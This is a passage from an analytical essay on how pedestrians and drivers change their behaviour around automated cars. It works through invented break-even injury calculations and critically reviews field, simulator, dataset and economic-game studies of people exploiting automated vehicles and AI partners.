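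How much pedestrians could change their behavior also depends on local custom. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, pedestrians in Manhattan often assert their priority at crossings and drivers expect it, while in many other places pedestrians let cars go first. Behavior has less room to change in a city where people already step out than in one where they never do.

#### Three futures

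Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* summarises three possible outcomes that Millard-Ball sketches. In the first, pedestrians take over the streets of the inner city, and cars drop their passengers at its edge. In the second, governments respond with fences and fines, and put the legal liability for accidents mostly on pedestrians who break the rules. In the third, people decide that automated cars are too slow in town and keep driving themselves. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, quotes him as writing that human drivers "retain the credible threat" of hitting a jaywalker.

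These futures imply very different values of σ₁ for a safety estimate. Many people step out in front of automated cars in the first, few do in the second, and the third has fewer automated cars. An assessor can't choose among them from a model of the car alone, because the outcome depends partly on what city governments do.

The game mostly predicts delay, since a car that always stops doesn't injure anyone. It predicts injuries only if we also assume that real cars occasionally fail to stop.

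### Injuries per million encounters

All the numbers in this example are invented. In the test script, 1% of pedestrians step out in front of an approaching car. When this happens, the automated car fails to stop once in 10,000 times and a human driver once in 500, and each failure injures one person. In a million encounters, 10,000 pedestrians step out, so the automated car injures 1 person and the human driver injures 20. A developer could truthfully report that the automated car is twenty times safer in this test.

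Now suppose that pedestrians learn how the automated car behaves and 30% of them step out in front of it, while they treat human drivers as before. A million encounters with the automated car then include 300,000 step-outs and 30 injuries. A million encounters with human drivers still include 20 injuries, so the comparison has reversed even though the automated car is as good at stopping as it was.

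The break-even point is the step-out rate *s* at which the two figures are equal:

s × 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 20, so s = 20%

In general, the automated car loses its advantage when the step-out rate rises by the same factor as the car's advantage in stopping, which here is 20. An assessor may be able to judge whether a twentyfold rise is plausible, even though it is hard to predict how many people will step out.

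The example also shows that the general limit can be far larger than the actual change. The pedestrian makes one decision per encounter, and the distribution of that decision moves by 0.29, so total variation alone would allow up to 290,000 extra injuries per million encounters. The actual increase is only 29, because the car stops for all but one in 10,000 of the people who step out.

### Changing the assumptions

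That fact may also stop being true once people adapt. A pedestrian who crosses deliberately is probably watching the car and choosing the moment, so they should be easier to stop for than a child running after a ball. But people who trust the car may step out when it is closer. Drivers seem to do something similar. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) found that they cut in about 2 metres closer to automated cars than to human-driven ones. The table uses the same invented example to show how much this matters.

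| Pedestrians in front of the automated car | Injuries per million encounters |
|---|---|
| 1% step out, as in the script | 1 |
| 30% step out, and the car fails as often as before | 30 |
| 1% step out by mistake and 29% on purpose, and the car fails a tenth as often for the second group | 3.9 |
| 30% step out at shorter gaps, and the car fails twice as often | 60 |
| 5% step out at shorter gaps, and the car fails twice as often | 10 |
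| *Human driver, 1% step out* | *20* |

In the third row, the comparison can't reverse. Even if every pedestrian who isn't careless stepped out on purpose, the automated car would injure about 11 people per million encounters. Its figure stays below 20, however often people step out, if it fails in fewer than about one in 52,000 deliberate crossings. A tester could investigate this failure rate on a track before anyone knows how the public will behave, as long as the dummy pedestrians step out at the gaps real people would choose. If the gaps shrink enough to double the failure rate, the break-even step-out rate falls from 20% to 10%.

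#### How strong the temptation can get

A pedestrian who knows the risk will step out only when the time saved is worth it. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, measure how bad a collision is by how much time a person would give up to avoid it. For someone who would save 10 seconds by crossing in front of the automated car in the example, stepping out is worthwhile only if they would give up less than about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, to avoid being injured. Most people would surely give up more than that, so a well-informed pedestrian would wait.

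This limits the number of injuries. If every pedestrian considers an injury as bad as losing a million seconds (about twelve days) and crosses only to save 10 seconds, nobody will accept a risk above one in 100,000. Even if every pedestrian steps out, those who do it on purpose will then suffer at most about 10 injuries per million encounters, half the human driver's figure.

The ceiling holds only for people who know the risk, and experience is a bad way to learn it. Someone who stepped out in front of the car every day would see it fail about once in 27 years, and anyone who hadn't seen it fail would reasonably conclude that it always stops. So the danger comes more from people who believe there is no risk than from people who weigh the odds. A well-publicised accident might correct that belief for a while.

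Seconds of delay are a convenient unit for how much pedestrians want to avoid a collision, but this is hard to measure safely. Soni and Fox had 27 people each make 20 crossings in front of a real automated vehicle that did not always yield. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps to match. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested moments, and were more likely to give way the closer they got to the point of collision. In the game that best fitted their behaviour, a collision was as bad as a 3-second delay, whereas Soni and Fox would expect something like millions of seconds in real traffic. They suggest that participants were mostly protecting their personal space, which is plausible with a vehicle that slow.

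Three emergency stops in the same experiment are probably more informative than the 3 seconds. A safety operator in the vehicle had to make them, and the pedestrians involved later said they had deliberately been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they fit the idea that people take more risks when they believe a safeguard will protect them.

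#### Effects on other cars and on how bad the injuries are

The example holds the human driver's figure at 20, which assumes that pedestrians change their behavior only around automated cars. Suppose the new habit spreads a little, and 2% of pedestrians now step out in front of human drivers. Those drivers would then injure 40 people per million encounters. If half the cars are automated and injure 30, the street has 35 injuries per million encounters, compared with 20 before the automated cars arrived. But a comparison by type of car would show automated cars as safer, with 30 injuries against 40. An assessor who suspects this kind of spillover should compare whole streets with and without automated cars.

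Counting injuries also ignores how severe they are. According to figures that Michieli and Badia attribute to the World Health Organization, about 10% of pedestrians die when hit at 30 km/h and about 50% at 45 km/h. If the automated car always braked to 30 km/h before impact and the human driver hit people at 45 km/h, the automated car's 30 injuries would include about 3 deaths and the human driver's 20 would include about 10. The automated car would cause more injuries but far fewer deaths. It would therefore help to specify which harm a safety claim covers before calculating a break-even point.

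### Putting adapted drivers into a traffic model

Drivers affect one another, so the effect of a change in their behaviour can't always be calculated by simple multiplication, as it can for a pedestrian's decision to cross. A *microsimulation*, which models each car individually, can track these interactions. Two studies from 2025 use one, but they differ in whether the human drivers really adapt.

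In *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues (2025) recorded 160 people driving along 12 km of two-lane highway in a driving simulator. They used the recordings to choose settings for the human drivers in the traffic simulator VISSIM, then made 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the simulated cars automated. The automated cars stayed either 1 second (the "aggressive" version) or 3 seconds (the "cautious" version) behind the car ahead.

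As the share of automated cars rose, human drivers followed more closely and braked more gently. At a 75% share, their average following time had fallen by 0.56 standard deviations among aggressive automated cars and by 0.70 among cautious ones. Lane changes depended more on the automated cars' style. Human drivers changed lanes much less often as the share of aggressive cars rose, but they changed lanes more often than in ordinary traffic when the automated cars were cautious and left larger gaps to move into. This increase was largest at a 50% share.

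Saljoqi and colleagues call these changes *behavioural adaptation*, the usual term for how road users change their behaviour after a new vehicle or device arrives. But the simulated drivers were only reactive, since they followed the same calibrated model at every share of automated cars. The researchers acknowledge that they left out intentional changes that come from trust or emotion.

The study is still useful as a baseline. Some closer following and extra lane-changing would appear even if nobody had formed an opinion about automated cars, so a tester who sees them on a real road can't attribute all of them to learning. But the study doesn't show whether the road became more dangerous, because shorter following times suggest more risk, gentler braking suggests less, and the two aren't combined into a collision rate.

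To isolate the effect of learning, a tester could run the same traffic twice, once with drivers' ordinary settings and once with settings measured after they have become familiar with the automated cars. Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025) come closer to this in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*. They used a driving simulator to measure which gaps people accept at a T-junction when the traffic includes automated cars that drive defensively, less defensively or much like a human. These measurements give the *critical gap*, the smallest gap a driver is willing to take, which a traffic model can use as an input.

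Reddy and colleagues want to predict how efficiently traffic flows through the junction, not how many people get hurt. Shorter critical gaps might well improve flow, because drivers in the side road would wait less. To estimate injuries with the same kind of model, a tester would also need to know how often the automated car fails to stop at each size of gap, including gaps that hardly anyone takes in front of a human driver.

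## Measure how drivers and pedestrians treat automated cars

The break-even calculations need measurements of how often people step out or cut in front of automated cars, and how close they come. Some exist, mostly from small experiments or from recordings that companies made for other purposes. Before using one, an assessor should check whether the encounters with automated cars differed from those with human drivers in what people believed about the car, how the car drove, or the traffic around it. An experimenter can change one of these and keep the others the same. On a public road all three vary together, but people there are making real trips and could be hurt in a crash.

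### One car, with and without a sticker

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) changed only whether drivers were led to believe they were meeting an automated car. In July 2020, 18 men drove their own cars along a straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands, where they repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius with the same professional driver. In some runs, the Prius driver kept his hands in view at the top of the steering wheel. In others, he held the bottom of the wheel, and the Prius carried a fake laser sensor on its roof and a sticker that read "Self-driving". Each participant had a practice run, three runs with the ordinary-looking car and six with the car made to look automated.

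At the start of a run, the participant sat parked while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out in front of it, which gave his critical gap in seconds. He then followed the Prius for about a kilometre, until it slowed down and gave him a reason to overtake.

Critical gaps were significantly shorter in front of the "automated" car. Before the last three of those runs, 17 of the 18 participants read a short text about the car. One version praised it for driving very safely and predicting what others would do, and the other warned that it could not always detect its surroundings. The average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds among those who read the praise. Among those who read the warning, it fell from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds, which could easily be chance. After overtaking, participants moved back in 1.7 seconds ahead of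 the "automated" car when they had read nothing and 1.3 seconds ahead after reading the praise, which leaves about 4.5 metres less room at 40 km/h.

The car, its driver and its speed stayed the same, so participants had no reason to treat the Prius differently except its label. In symbols, π was constant and only people's beliefs about π changed. Drivers might leave a shorter gap behind a real automated car because it brakes earlier than a person would, and that effect would be hard to separate from trust. The professional driver knew which role he was playing, but his average speed with a participant behind him differed by only about 1 km/h between the two roles.

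The differences appeared when the Prius was behind the participant and so was partly responsible for keeping a safe distance. When participants followed it, half left more room for the "automated" version and half left less. Soni and colleagues suggest that people expect an automated car to take more of the responsibility when it is behind them. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, testers would have reason to concentrate on what happens in front of the automated car. The lack of a difference in following is weaker evidence, though, because the position sensors were accurate only to 4 metres, or about a quarter of a second at 60 km/h.

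#### How far to trust the result

The men indicated a gap by lowering a hand and did not have to drive into it, so the absolute values may not match what they would do in traffic. The difference between the two conditions is still informative, because both were measured with the same gesture. The men had also seen photographs of the two versions beforehand and could guess what the experiment was about. They could see a person in the driver's seat and said they felt safe because he could take over, which may be why the warning had so little effect.

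The effect of the praise was measured in only nine people. They read it after meeting the car several times, so practice could explain part of the change. The group that read the warning had the same practice, and its average fell by only 0.18 seconds. This is evidence against practice as the main cause, unless the warning offset the effect of practice.

Other experiments found no effect of labelling. Soni and colleagues cite a simulator study by Fuest and colleagues (2020) in which marking the automated car didn't change how people drove. In another, by Reddy and colleagues (2022), drivers left the same gap whether or not they could recognise the car as automated, according to the summary in *It's just another car driving* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2025). So a label can change behaviour, but not reliably. What people have heard about the car may matter more than whether they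 can identify it as automated.

### Cars that yield and cars that don't

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analyse an experiment that instead varied the car's behaviour. Fifty New York City drivers in virtual-reality headsets met automated cars at a junction with yield signs. One kind of car always yielded, one never did, and a third decided when to go using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. The simulator matched the automated car's speed to the participant's so that both arrived at about the same time.

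The table adds up their counts of who crossed first.

| Automated car | Human first when the car had priority | Human first when the human had priority | Human first overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 72% | 81% | 76% |
| Imitates human drivers | 45% | 69% | 58% |
| Never yields | 4% | 5% | 5% |

(The last column includes a layout in which neither side clearly had priority.)

Having priority raised the human's chance of going first by 24 percentage points with the human-like car, but by only 9 with the car that always yielded. Much of this difference comes from the car's own behavior, because if it always waits, even a hesitant driver without priority usually ends up going first. The smaller effect is therefore weak evidence that people stop respecting priority once a car gives way to everybody.

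How the drivers accelerated and braked is better evidence. Broaddus and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a driver's acceleration from both cars' positions over three seconds, with a half-second delay for reaction time. In one layout, drivers braked when the yielding or human-like car came close, but accelerated as the never-yielding car crossed, apparently because they expected it to be gone by the time they got there. Where priority was unclear, they accelerated earlier with the yielding car than with the other two.

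So drivers are reactive, responding to a car's driving style within a few seconds. The formula doesn't include earlier encounters, so it can't show whether drivers are also adaptive. Each driver contributed about 12 trials. Comparing the early trials with the late ones would be an easy way to look for learning, but the analysis pools them.

Time pressure also matters. In a German driving simulator, Trende and colleagues (2019) put 17 drivers under time pressure at a junction. According to Soni and colleagues' summary, the drivers were more likely to take a gap in front of an automated car than in front of a human driver. In the crossing game, being in a hurry increases the benefit of going first, which makes a given risk easier to accept. Experiments whose participants are not in a hurry may therefore understate how often people take gaps in front of automated cars at rush hour.

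Soni and colleagues also cite a study by Gouy and colleagues (2014) in which 42 people in a British simulator drove near a platoon of automated vehicles travelling close together. The drivers shortened their own following distances, although they were not part of the platoon.

### Cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published short recordings of its cars and the traffic around them. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, published in May 2026, searched 25,906 of these scenes. It found 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver nearby. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres when cutting in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres when cutting in front of another human driver. In cases where the car behind was travelling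 at 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so speed explains little of the difference.

People left fewer long gaps in front of the Waymo car than in front of human drivers, but also fewer very short ones. In front of the Waymo car, 68.0% of the gaps were under 10 metres, compared with 51.8% for human drivers, but only 9.1% were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4%. A tester who made every simulated cut-in 2 metres closer would therefore overstate how often very close cut-ins happen, and these are the most likely to cause harm.

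#### Were the gaps closing?

The paper says that drivers approach the automated car at a higher closing speed. Its own figures point the other way. The speed difference it reports is the speed of the car cutting in minus that of the car behind, with a median of 6.9 km/h for the Waymo car. A typical cutting-in car was thus pulling away. Time to collision exists only when a gap is closing, and the paper could calculate it for just 61 of the 706 cut-ins. In the other 91.4% the gap was steady or growing. (One passage states that the Waymo car was at least as fast as the other car in those cases. If it had been faster, the gap would have been closing and there would have been a time to collision.)

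At the median speed difference, a gap of 7.6 metres grows to more than 11 metres in two seconds. A short gap behind a faster car is a very different hazard from the slower car in the regulator's cut-in scenario. Waymo's cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, a deceleration of about 0.3 m/s², which is much gentler than ordinary braking. The paper replays one cut-in in detail as representative, but its gap was closing at 3 m/s when the other car entered the lane, so it belongs to the unusual 8.6%. The study gives some evidence that σ has changed, but almost none about how harm has changed.

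#### Problems with the measurement

The gaps at entry may be wrong. The paper defines the minimum distance as the smallest separation between bumpers during the whole lane change, so it can't be larger than the gap at any moment of it. Yet the median minimum is 12.10 metres for the Waymo car and 13.21 for human drivers, several metres more than the gaps at entry. The discrepancies are roughly a car's length, so one of the two distances may be measured between the cars' centres. A 2-metre difference in the gaps is hard to rely on when a discrepancy of about 4 metres is unexplained.

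The lane changes are also suspiciously quick, with a median duration of 0.6 seconds, barely above the detector's 0.5-second minimum. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) found averages of 3.6 to 4.6 seconds in the same collection of recordings. Some of the difference arises because that paper times the whole manoeuvre and the cut-in study times only its last part. The detector may also have counted drifting, or jumps in a car's recorded position, as lane changes.

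Even if the 2-metre difference is real, it could come from how the Waymo car drives rather than from what other drivers think of it. The paper acknowledges that the car keeps a larger distance from the vehicle ahead and so may create the openings itself. An overtaking driver who sees plenty of empty road in front of the car can start moving over as soon as they have passed its bumper, but may not have that space in front of a human driver who follows closely.

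To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to record the gaps that drivers refused as well as those they took, because completed cut-ins alone don't show how often drivers accept a gap. If drivers take one in five 7-metre gaps in front of automated cars and one in ten in front of human drivers, they are treating automated cars differently.

#### A gentler picture from the same recordings

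Chung and colleagues studied 7,636 lane changes and sorted the drivers into two groups they call cooperative and defective. The cooperative group moved over more slowly, at a smaller angle and with less sideways acceleration. They counted 61% of the human drivers who moved in front of a Waymo car as cooperative, compared with 57% of those who moved in front of another human driver.

This is compatible with the shorter gaps, since a driver can move smoothly into a small space, but it makes it less likely that the shorter gaps come from people forcing their way in. Chung and colleagues warn that the dataset has inaccuracies and present their work mainly as a method, so the 4-point difference is at most weak evidence.

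Chung and colleagues also estimated what each driver stood to gain from either style, and used these estimates to work out which game the two were playing. Chicken, the game Millard-Ball uses to model pedestrians, rarely fitted. From the perspective of the human changing lanes, it fitted only 2 of the 1,706 lane changes in front of a Waymo car. They inferred the gains from behaviour, and only in successful lane changes, which excludes attempts in which nobody gave way. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model of pedestrians at a kerb also describes drivers on a multi-lane road.

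### Junctions where everyone has to stop

At junctions where every approach has a stop sign, drivers have to settle among themselves who goes first. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) compared these encounters in recordings from Waymo and Lyft, whose test cars drove more cautiously than Waymo's. At each moment of the approach, they estimated which car would first reach the point where the two paths met. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had more often been on course to arrive second than those who went ahead of a Waymo car. Rahmani and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers take advantage of the Lyft cars' caution.

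This pattern might be a sign that drivers bully Lyft cars. However, the predicted order changes when either car changes speed, so a Lyft car that slowed down unnecessarily would produce the same pattern even if the other driver did nothing unusual. Any bullying was also mild. At crossings, Lyft cars needed to brake at an average of 0.65 m/s² to avoid a collision, compared with 0.61 m/s² for human drivers in the same position.

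The contrast with Waymo is less certain than it looks. The study compares approaches in which the human went first with those in which the automated car did, using the largest distance between the two cumulative distributions. This distance is 0.18 at crossings and 0.25 at merges for Lyft, and 0.13 and 0.15 for Waymo. Only Lyft's values are statistically significant, probably in large part because its sample is larger.

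Humans who went second at merges also reached the shared point sooner after a Lyft car (3.3 seconds) than after another human driver (4.6 seconds), and they needed to brake harder. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that people slowed down late because they were unsure whether the automated car was going or waiting. If so, some of the risk comes from confusion, which experience should reduce. Adaptation could therefore make these encounters safer even if it makes others more dangerous.

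Each developer needs its own measurements. If drivers treat a hesitant car differently from an assertive one, an assessor can't apply a σ₁ measured around one company's car to another company's car, or even to the same company's car after a major update.

### Following an automated car

Researchers have studied car-following more than anything else in this field, and their results conflict. Soni and colleagues summarise small field tests by Rahmati and colleagues (2019), Zhao and colleagues (2020) and Mahdinia and colleagues (2021). Larger samples come from Lyft's and Waymo's recordings. In *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 70,000 cases from the Lyft recordings, partly because earlier analyses of the Waymo recordings by Wen and by Hu had disagreed. *Sharing the Road*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues, and *Modeling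 the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, by Wen, Jian and He, are two further analyses of the Waymo recordings.

| Study | Evidence | Distance kept behind the automated car, compared with a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Rahmati and colleagues | 9 drivers, field test | Shorter |
| Mahdinia and colleagues | 9 drivers, field test | Slightly shorter |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 drivers, field test | Shorter for those who believed in the technology, longer for sceptics, the same for the rest |
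| Soni and colleagues | 18 drivers, disguised car | The same |
| Hu and colleagues | Waymo recordings | The same, but closer in congestion |
| Wen and colleagues | 264 cases behind Waymo cars | Depends on how the drivers are grouped |
| Huang and colleagues | 229 cases behind Waymo cars | Shorter at low speed, longer at high speed |
| Li and colleagues | 29,449 cases behind Lyft cars | Shorter, 1.34 seconds against 1.51 |

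Zhao and colleagues' result suggests one reason for the conflict. If believers follow more closely and sceptics leave more room, the average change depends on how many of each took part, which is largely luck with nine or ten drivers. An average of zero could also hide real changes in both directions. The drivers who follow more closely matter more for safety, because the extra room one driver leaves doesn't make up for another who follows too closely.

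Wen and colleagues' figures show how much depends on the way a researcher groups the drivers. They sorted drivers into aggressive and non-aggressive ones, using their speed, acceleration and distance from the car ahead. Within each group, people left slightly more time behind automated cars: 2.24 seconds against 1.98 for the aggressive, and 2.75 against 2.69 for the others. But 56% of the drivers behind automated cars counted as aggressive, and only 29% of those behind human drivers. Weighting the groups by size gives 2.46 and 2.48 seconds, which is practically the same. One could truthfully report that each type of driver keeps further back from automated cars, or that more people drive aggressively behind them. (The averages leave out 63 of the 264 drivers behind automated cars, who fitted neither group.)

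In Huang and colleagues' analysis, drivers left less time behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones when the car ahead was travelling below about 45 km/h, and more when it was above 85 km/h. The low-speed result deserves more weight because there were probably few cases above 85 km/h, and the model fits a straight line through all speeds. Wen and colleagues chose their cases from the same recordings by nearly the same rules, and their groups of drivers averaged only 32 to 39 km/h. Huang and colleagues also found that drivers left 0.78 metres more room at the side when they passed an automated car, though this comes from only 37 such passes and 26 of human-driven cars.

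Li and colleagues have by far the largest sample. The 0.17-second difference they found is about 2.4 metres at 50 km/h. All their data come from a fleet of 20 cars on one fixed route in Palo Alto, over four months. People behind the automated cars also spent more of their time following at a constant speed, 55% compared with 47% behind human drivers. It is easier to stay close to a car that rarely changes speed, so a shorter distance doesn't necessarily mean that the driver trusted the car in front or even noticed that it was automated.

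The recordings may also be biased, because the sensors are on the automated car and record the driver right behind it more clearly than they record two other cars further away. Rahmani and colleagues cite published doubts of this kind about the car-following results.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Experimenters can't safely let people step out in front of a real car at normal speed, so Soni and Fox limited their car to 0.2 metres per second. Most studies instead use virtual reality, photographs or a disguised car. Nordhoff and colleagues reviewed this work and found mixed results. Some pedestrians accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars, while others waited until the car had stopped. Automation made no difference in one study, by Holländer and colleagues (2019).

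Trust seems to explain part of the variation, as it does among drivers. People who trusted automated cars more than human-driven ones crossed earlier. In a study by Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2020), people also crossed earlier when the car had an external display for communicating with pedestrians, though several other studies found that such displays had no effect. A display is part of the system's policy π, even if it doesn't control the brakes. A developer who adds one after the safety test may also change when people step out.

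In an experiment with video animations by Vlakveld and colleagues (2020), which Soni and colleagues summarise, cyclists said they would yield to the automated car more often after reading negative information about it. Soni and colleagues' drivers did not respond to negative information. The difference might be because cyclists have more to lose in a collision, but the cyclists were only stating an intention.

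### What residents say they do

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars operate. Of those who said how often they met the cars on foot, about three quarters met them at least once a week. The interviewees described what they remembered doing or seeing, so the numbers below count people who mentioned something and don't measure how often it happens.

Caution was the most common response. Nineteen people described being more careful or hesitant around the cars, 17 let them pass first, and 15 slowed down to leave more room. One said, "I probably won't cross in front of it." Ten people mentioned taking advantage of the cars by cutting them off, slowing them down, taking their right of way or deliberately stepping in front of them. Another 23 said they treated the cars like any other because the cars drove enough like humans.

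Ten out of 52 is a poor estimate of how common the behaviour is. People may not admit to it, and some of the ten may have been describing others. Seven interviewees came from an online forum about self-driving cars, whose members probably know more than most about what the cars will do. But the accounts show that deliberate exploitation happens outside experiments. A script in which everybody becomes bolder would probably be unrealistic, since more people described the opposite.

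### Is anyone learning?

The clearest case of adaptation among these studies comes from Soni and colleagues, who gave half of their participants two sentences praising the automated car. This was apparently enough to shorten those participants' gaps by more than a second, though the people and the car were the same. They adapted to the information within minutes. News coverage or a popular video could presumably have the same effect across a city.

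There is much less evidence that people learn from experience. Soni and colleagues found one possible sign: when participants slowed down behind the "automated" car before overtaking it, they tended to leave less room afterwards as the meetings went on (a correlation of −0.51 over about 30 overtakes). There was no trend when they overtook without slowing first. Participants received the texts partway through, so the praise may account for some of the decline. The trend could also be due to chance, since there were several measures to look at.

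The road recordings are too old and too short to settle the question. According to Huang and colleagues, Waymo first released the motion recordings in March 2021, so even the 2026 cut-in study probably describes traffic from before then, when few drivers can have met automated cars often. Broaddus and colleagues note that Waymo was advertising 400,000 trips a week by early 2026. The differences may have grown since the recordings, or faded as the cars became familiar. Each scene lasts at most about 25 seconds, and Lyft's data give every road user a new number in each scene, so nobody can follow a particular driver from one encounter to the next.

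Chung and colleagues simulated 400 vehicles on a grid and let each one copy a neighbour of its own type, with a higher probability if that neighbour had been doing better. Over 200 rounds the share of cooperative vehicles rose, whether automated cars made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the traffic. This hopeful prediction is the opposite of what Millard-Ball expects from pedestrians. But the simulated drivers know how well their neighbours are doing, which real drivers mostly don't, and their payoffs come from the same inferred gains as before.

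The evidence supports a difference at one moment, in some situations and for some people. It hardly supports learning over months, but none of these designs could have detected that.

A company with cars on the road could detect adaptation by logging the size of every gap in front of its cars, whether another driver took it, and how fast the other car was going. Suppose drivers take 10% of 7-metre gaps in the first month after the cars arrive and 18% in the twelfth, while the share in front of nearby human drivers stays at 10%. That would be hard to explain without adaptation, provided the automated cars' software was the same in both months. (Huang and colleagues could not find out whether Waymo had updated its software during the recordings.) If the cars reach different neighbourhoods at different times, the company can also check that the change follows the date of arrival rather than,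 say, the season. If it records how hard its cars had to brake, it can see whether the change in σ has affected H.

Until somebody publishes such data, a tester can build scenarios from the existing figures. One run might shorten drivers' critical gaps in front of the car by 1.2 seconds, the change that followed the praise in the Dutch experiment. Another might have drivers follow the car 0.17 seconds more closely, as they did behind Lyft's cars. If the harm rate stays acceptable when these changes are several times as large, it matters less whether people are still learning. But if the harm rate is unacceptable with the changes already measured, the developer has a problem even if people learn nothing more.

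## Find out why people take advantage of machines

To predict next year's gaps from today's, a tester has to assume something about why people left them. If drivers cut in close to automated cars because it saves time and has no downside for them, they should do it more often as the cars become more common and more people learn that it works. If they only want to see whether the car will brake, like the pedestrians who tested the safety operator in Soni and Fox's experiment, most of them will probably lose interest after a few tries, though this is a guess based on how novelty usually wears off. Others come closer because they correctly believe that the car can cope. If it can stop comfortably from the gap they choose, σ has changed but H has not.

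People who don't trust a car keep away from it, so the first months can look safe even if there is a problem. If the car turns out to be reliable, they become less cautious, and some may start to exploit it.

People may also want revenge. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, in which people gave up their own money to punish an unfair algorithm as often as they did to punish an unfair human. This motive depends on what the system has done to people, so a polite car might rarely provoke it, even if it is easy to exploit.

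Road recordings can't easily separate these motives, because they don't show what a driver expected the car to do. The praise in the Dutch field test described the car as both safe and good at predicting others, so it could have encouraged either accurate trust or exploitation. In a money game, an experimenter can set what each choice pays and ask players what they expect.

### Four games against a person or an AI

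For *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine such experiments with 1,975 American workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person played one game once, knowing whether the other player was an anonymous human or an AI. Each point was worth 2 cents. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

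In Chicken, both players choose at the same time. They get 70 points each if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player also gets 70 if both cooperate, but each gets 30 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing while the other gets 100. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 100 if both cooperate, a player who defects always gets 50, and one who cooperates alone gets nothing.

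| Game and role | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectation is statistically significant.

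#### How the games separate exploitation from mistrust

Mistrust can't explain why only 34% of second players in the Trust game cooperated with the AI, because they already knew it had cooperated with them. First players, who stood to lose if their partner was selfish, trusted the AI about as readily as they trusted a human.

In Chicken, mistrust would instead push people to cooperate. If *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 70p + 20(1 − p) on average and defecting earns 100p, so defecting earns more only when *p* is above 40%. Somebody who expected the AI to be selfish should therefore have cooperated more, to avoid ending up with nothing, but people cooperated less.

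The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply want to beat a machine. A player who defects against a cooperative partner wins by 50 points to 0, but would have earned 100 by cooperating. Few people defected, and cooperation rates did not differ significantly between human partners (86%) and the AI (80%). But among players who expected their partner to cooperate, cooperation fell from 98% with a human to 91% with the AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this to players being less confident in their predictions about the AI, so there may also have been a little mistrust.

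The evidence is much stronger for the Trust game than for the other two games in which exploitation pays. For the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the researchers used one-sided tests, which detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, both results would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. In four follow-up experiments with 636 people and new descriptions of the AI, players again exploited it in the Trust game, but the effect in Chicken was weaker. The researchers attribute this partly to people being generally more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic. They may be right, but the result is still least certain for Chicken, the game Millard-Ball uses to model a pedestrian crossing.

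### Guilt, and a comparison with Japan

A first player in the Trust game may cooperate only to earn more, so the second player doesn't necessarily owe them anything. The ninth experiment removed this excuse. After the participant passed up a small safe payment, the partner also gave up a safe payment, with nothing extra to gain, and let the participant either give both players $1 or take $2 and leave the partner with nothing. When the partner was human, 43% shared, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Those who took everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI.

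Guilt might also explain a difference between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares how 600 people in Japan and the earlier American participants played the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Japanese second players returned a human's trust 66% of the time and an AI's 56% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI.

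On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and American players rated theirs at 0.7. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5, while Japanese players felt similarly guilty about exploiting humans and AIs. Weaker guilt is a plausible explanation for exploiting machines, but players gave these ratings after choosing, and the comparison leaves out anyone whom guilt had stopped from exploiting their partner. Karpus and colleagues describe the link between guilt and exploitation as a correlation and mention other possible causes, such as greater concern for reputation in Japan.

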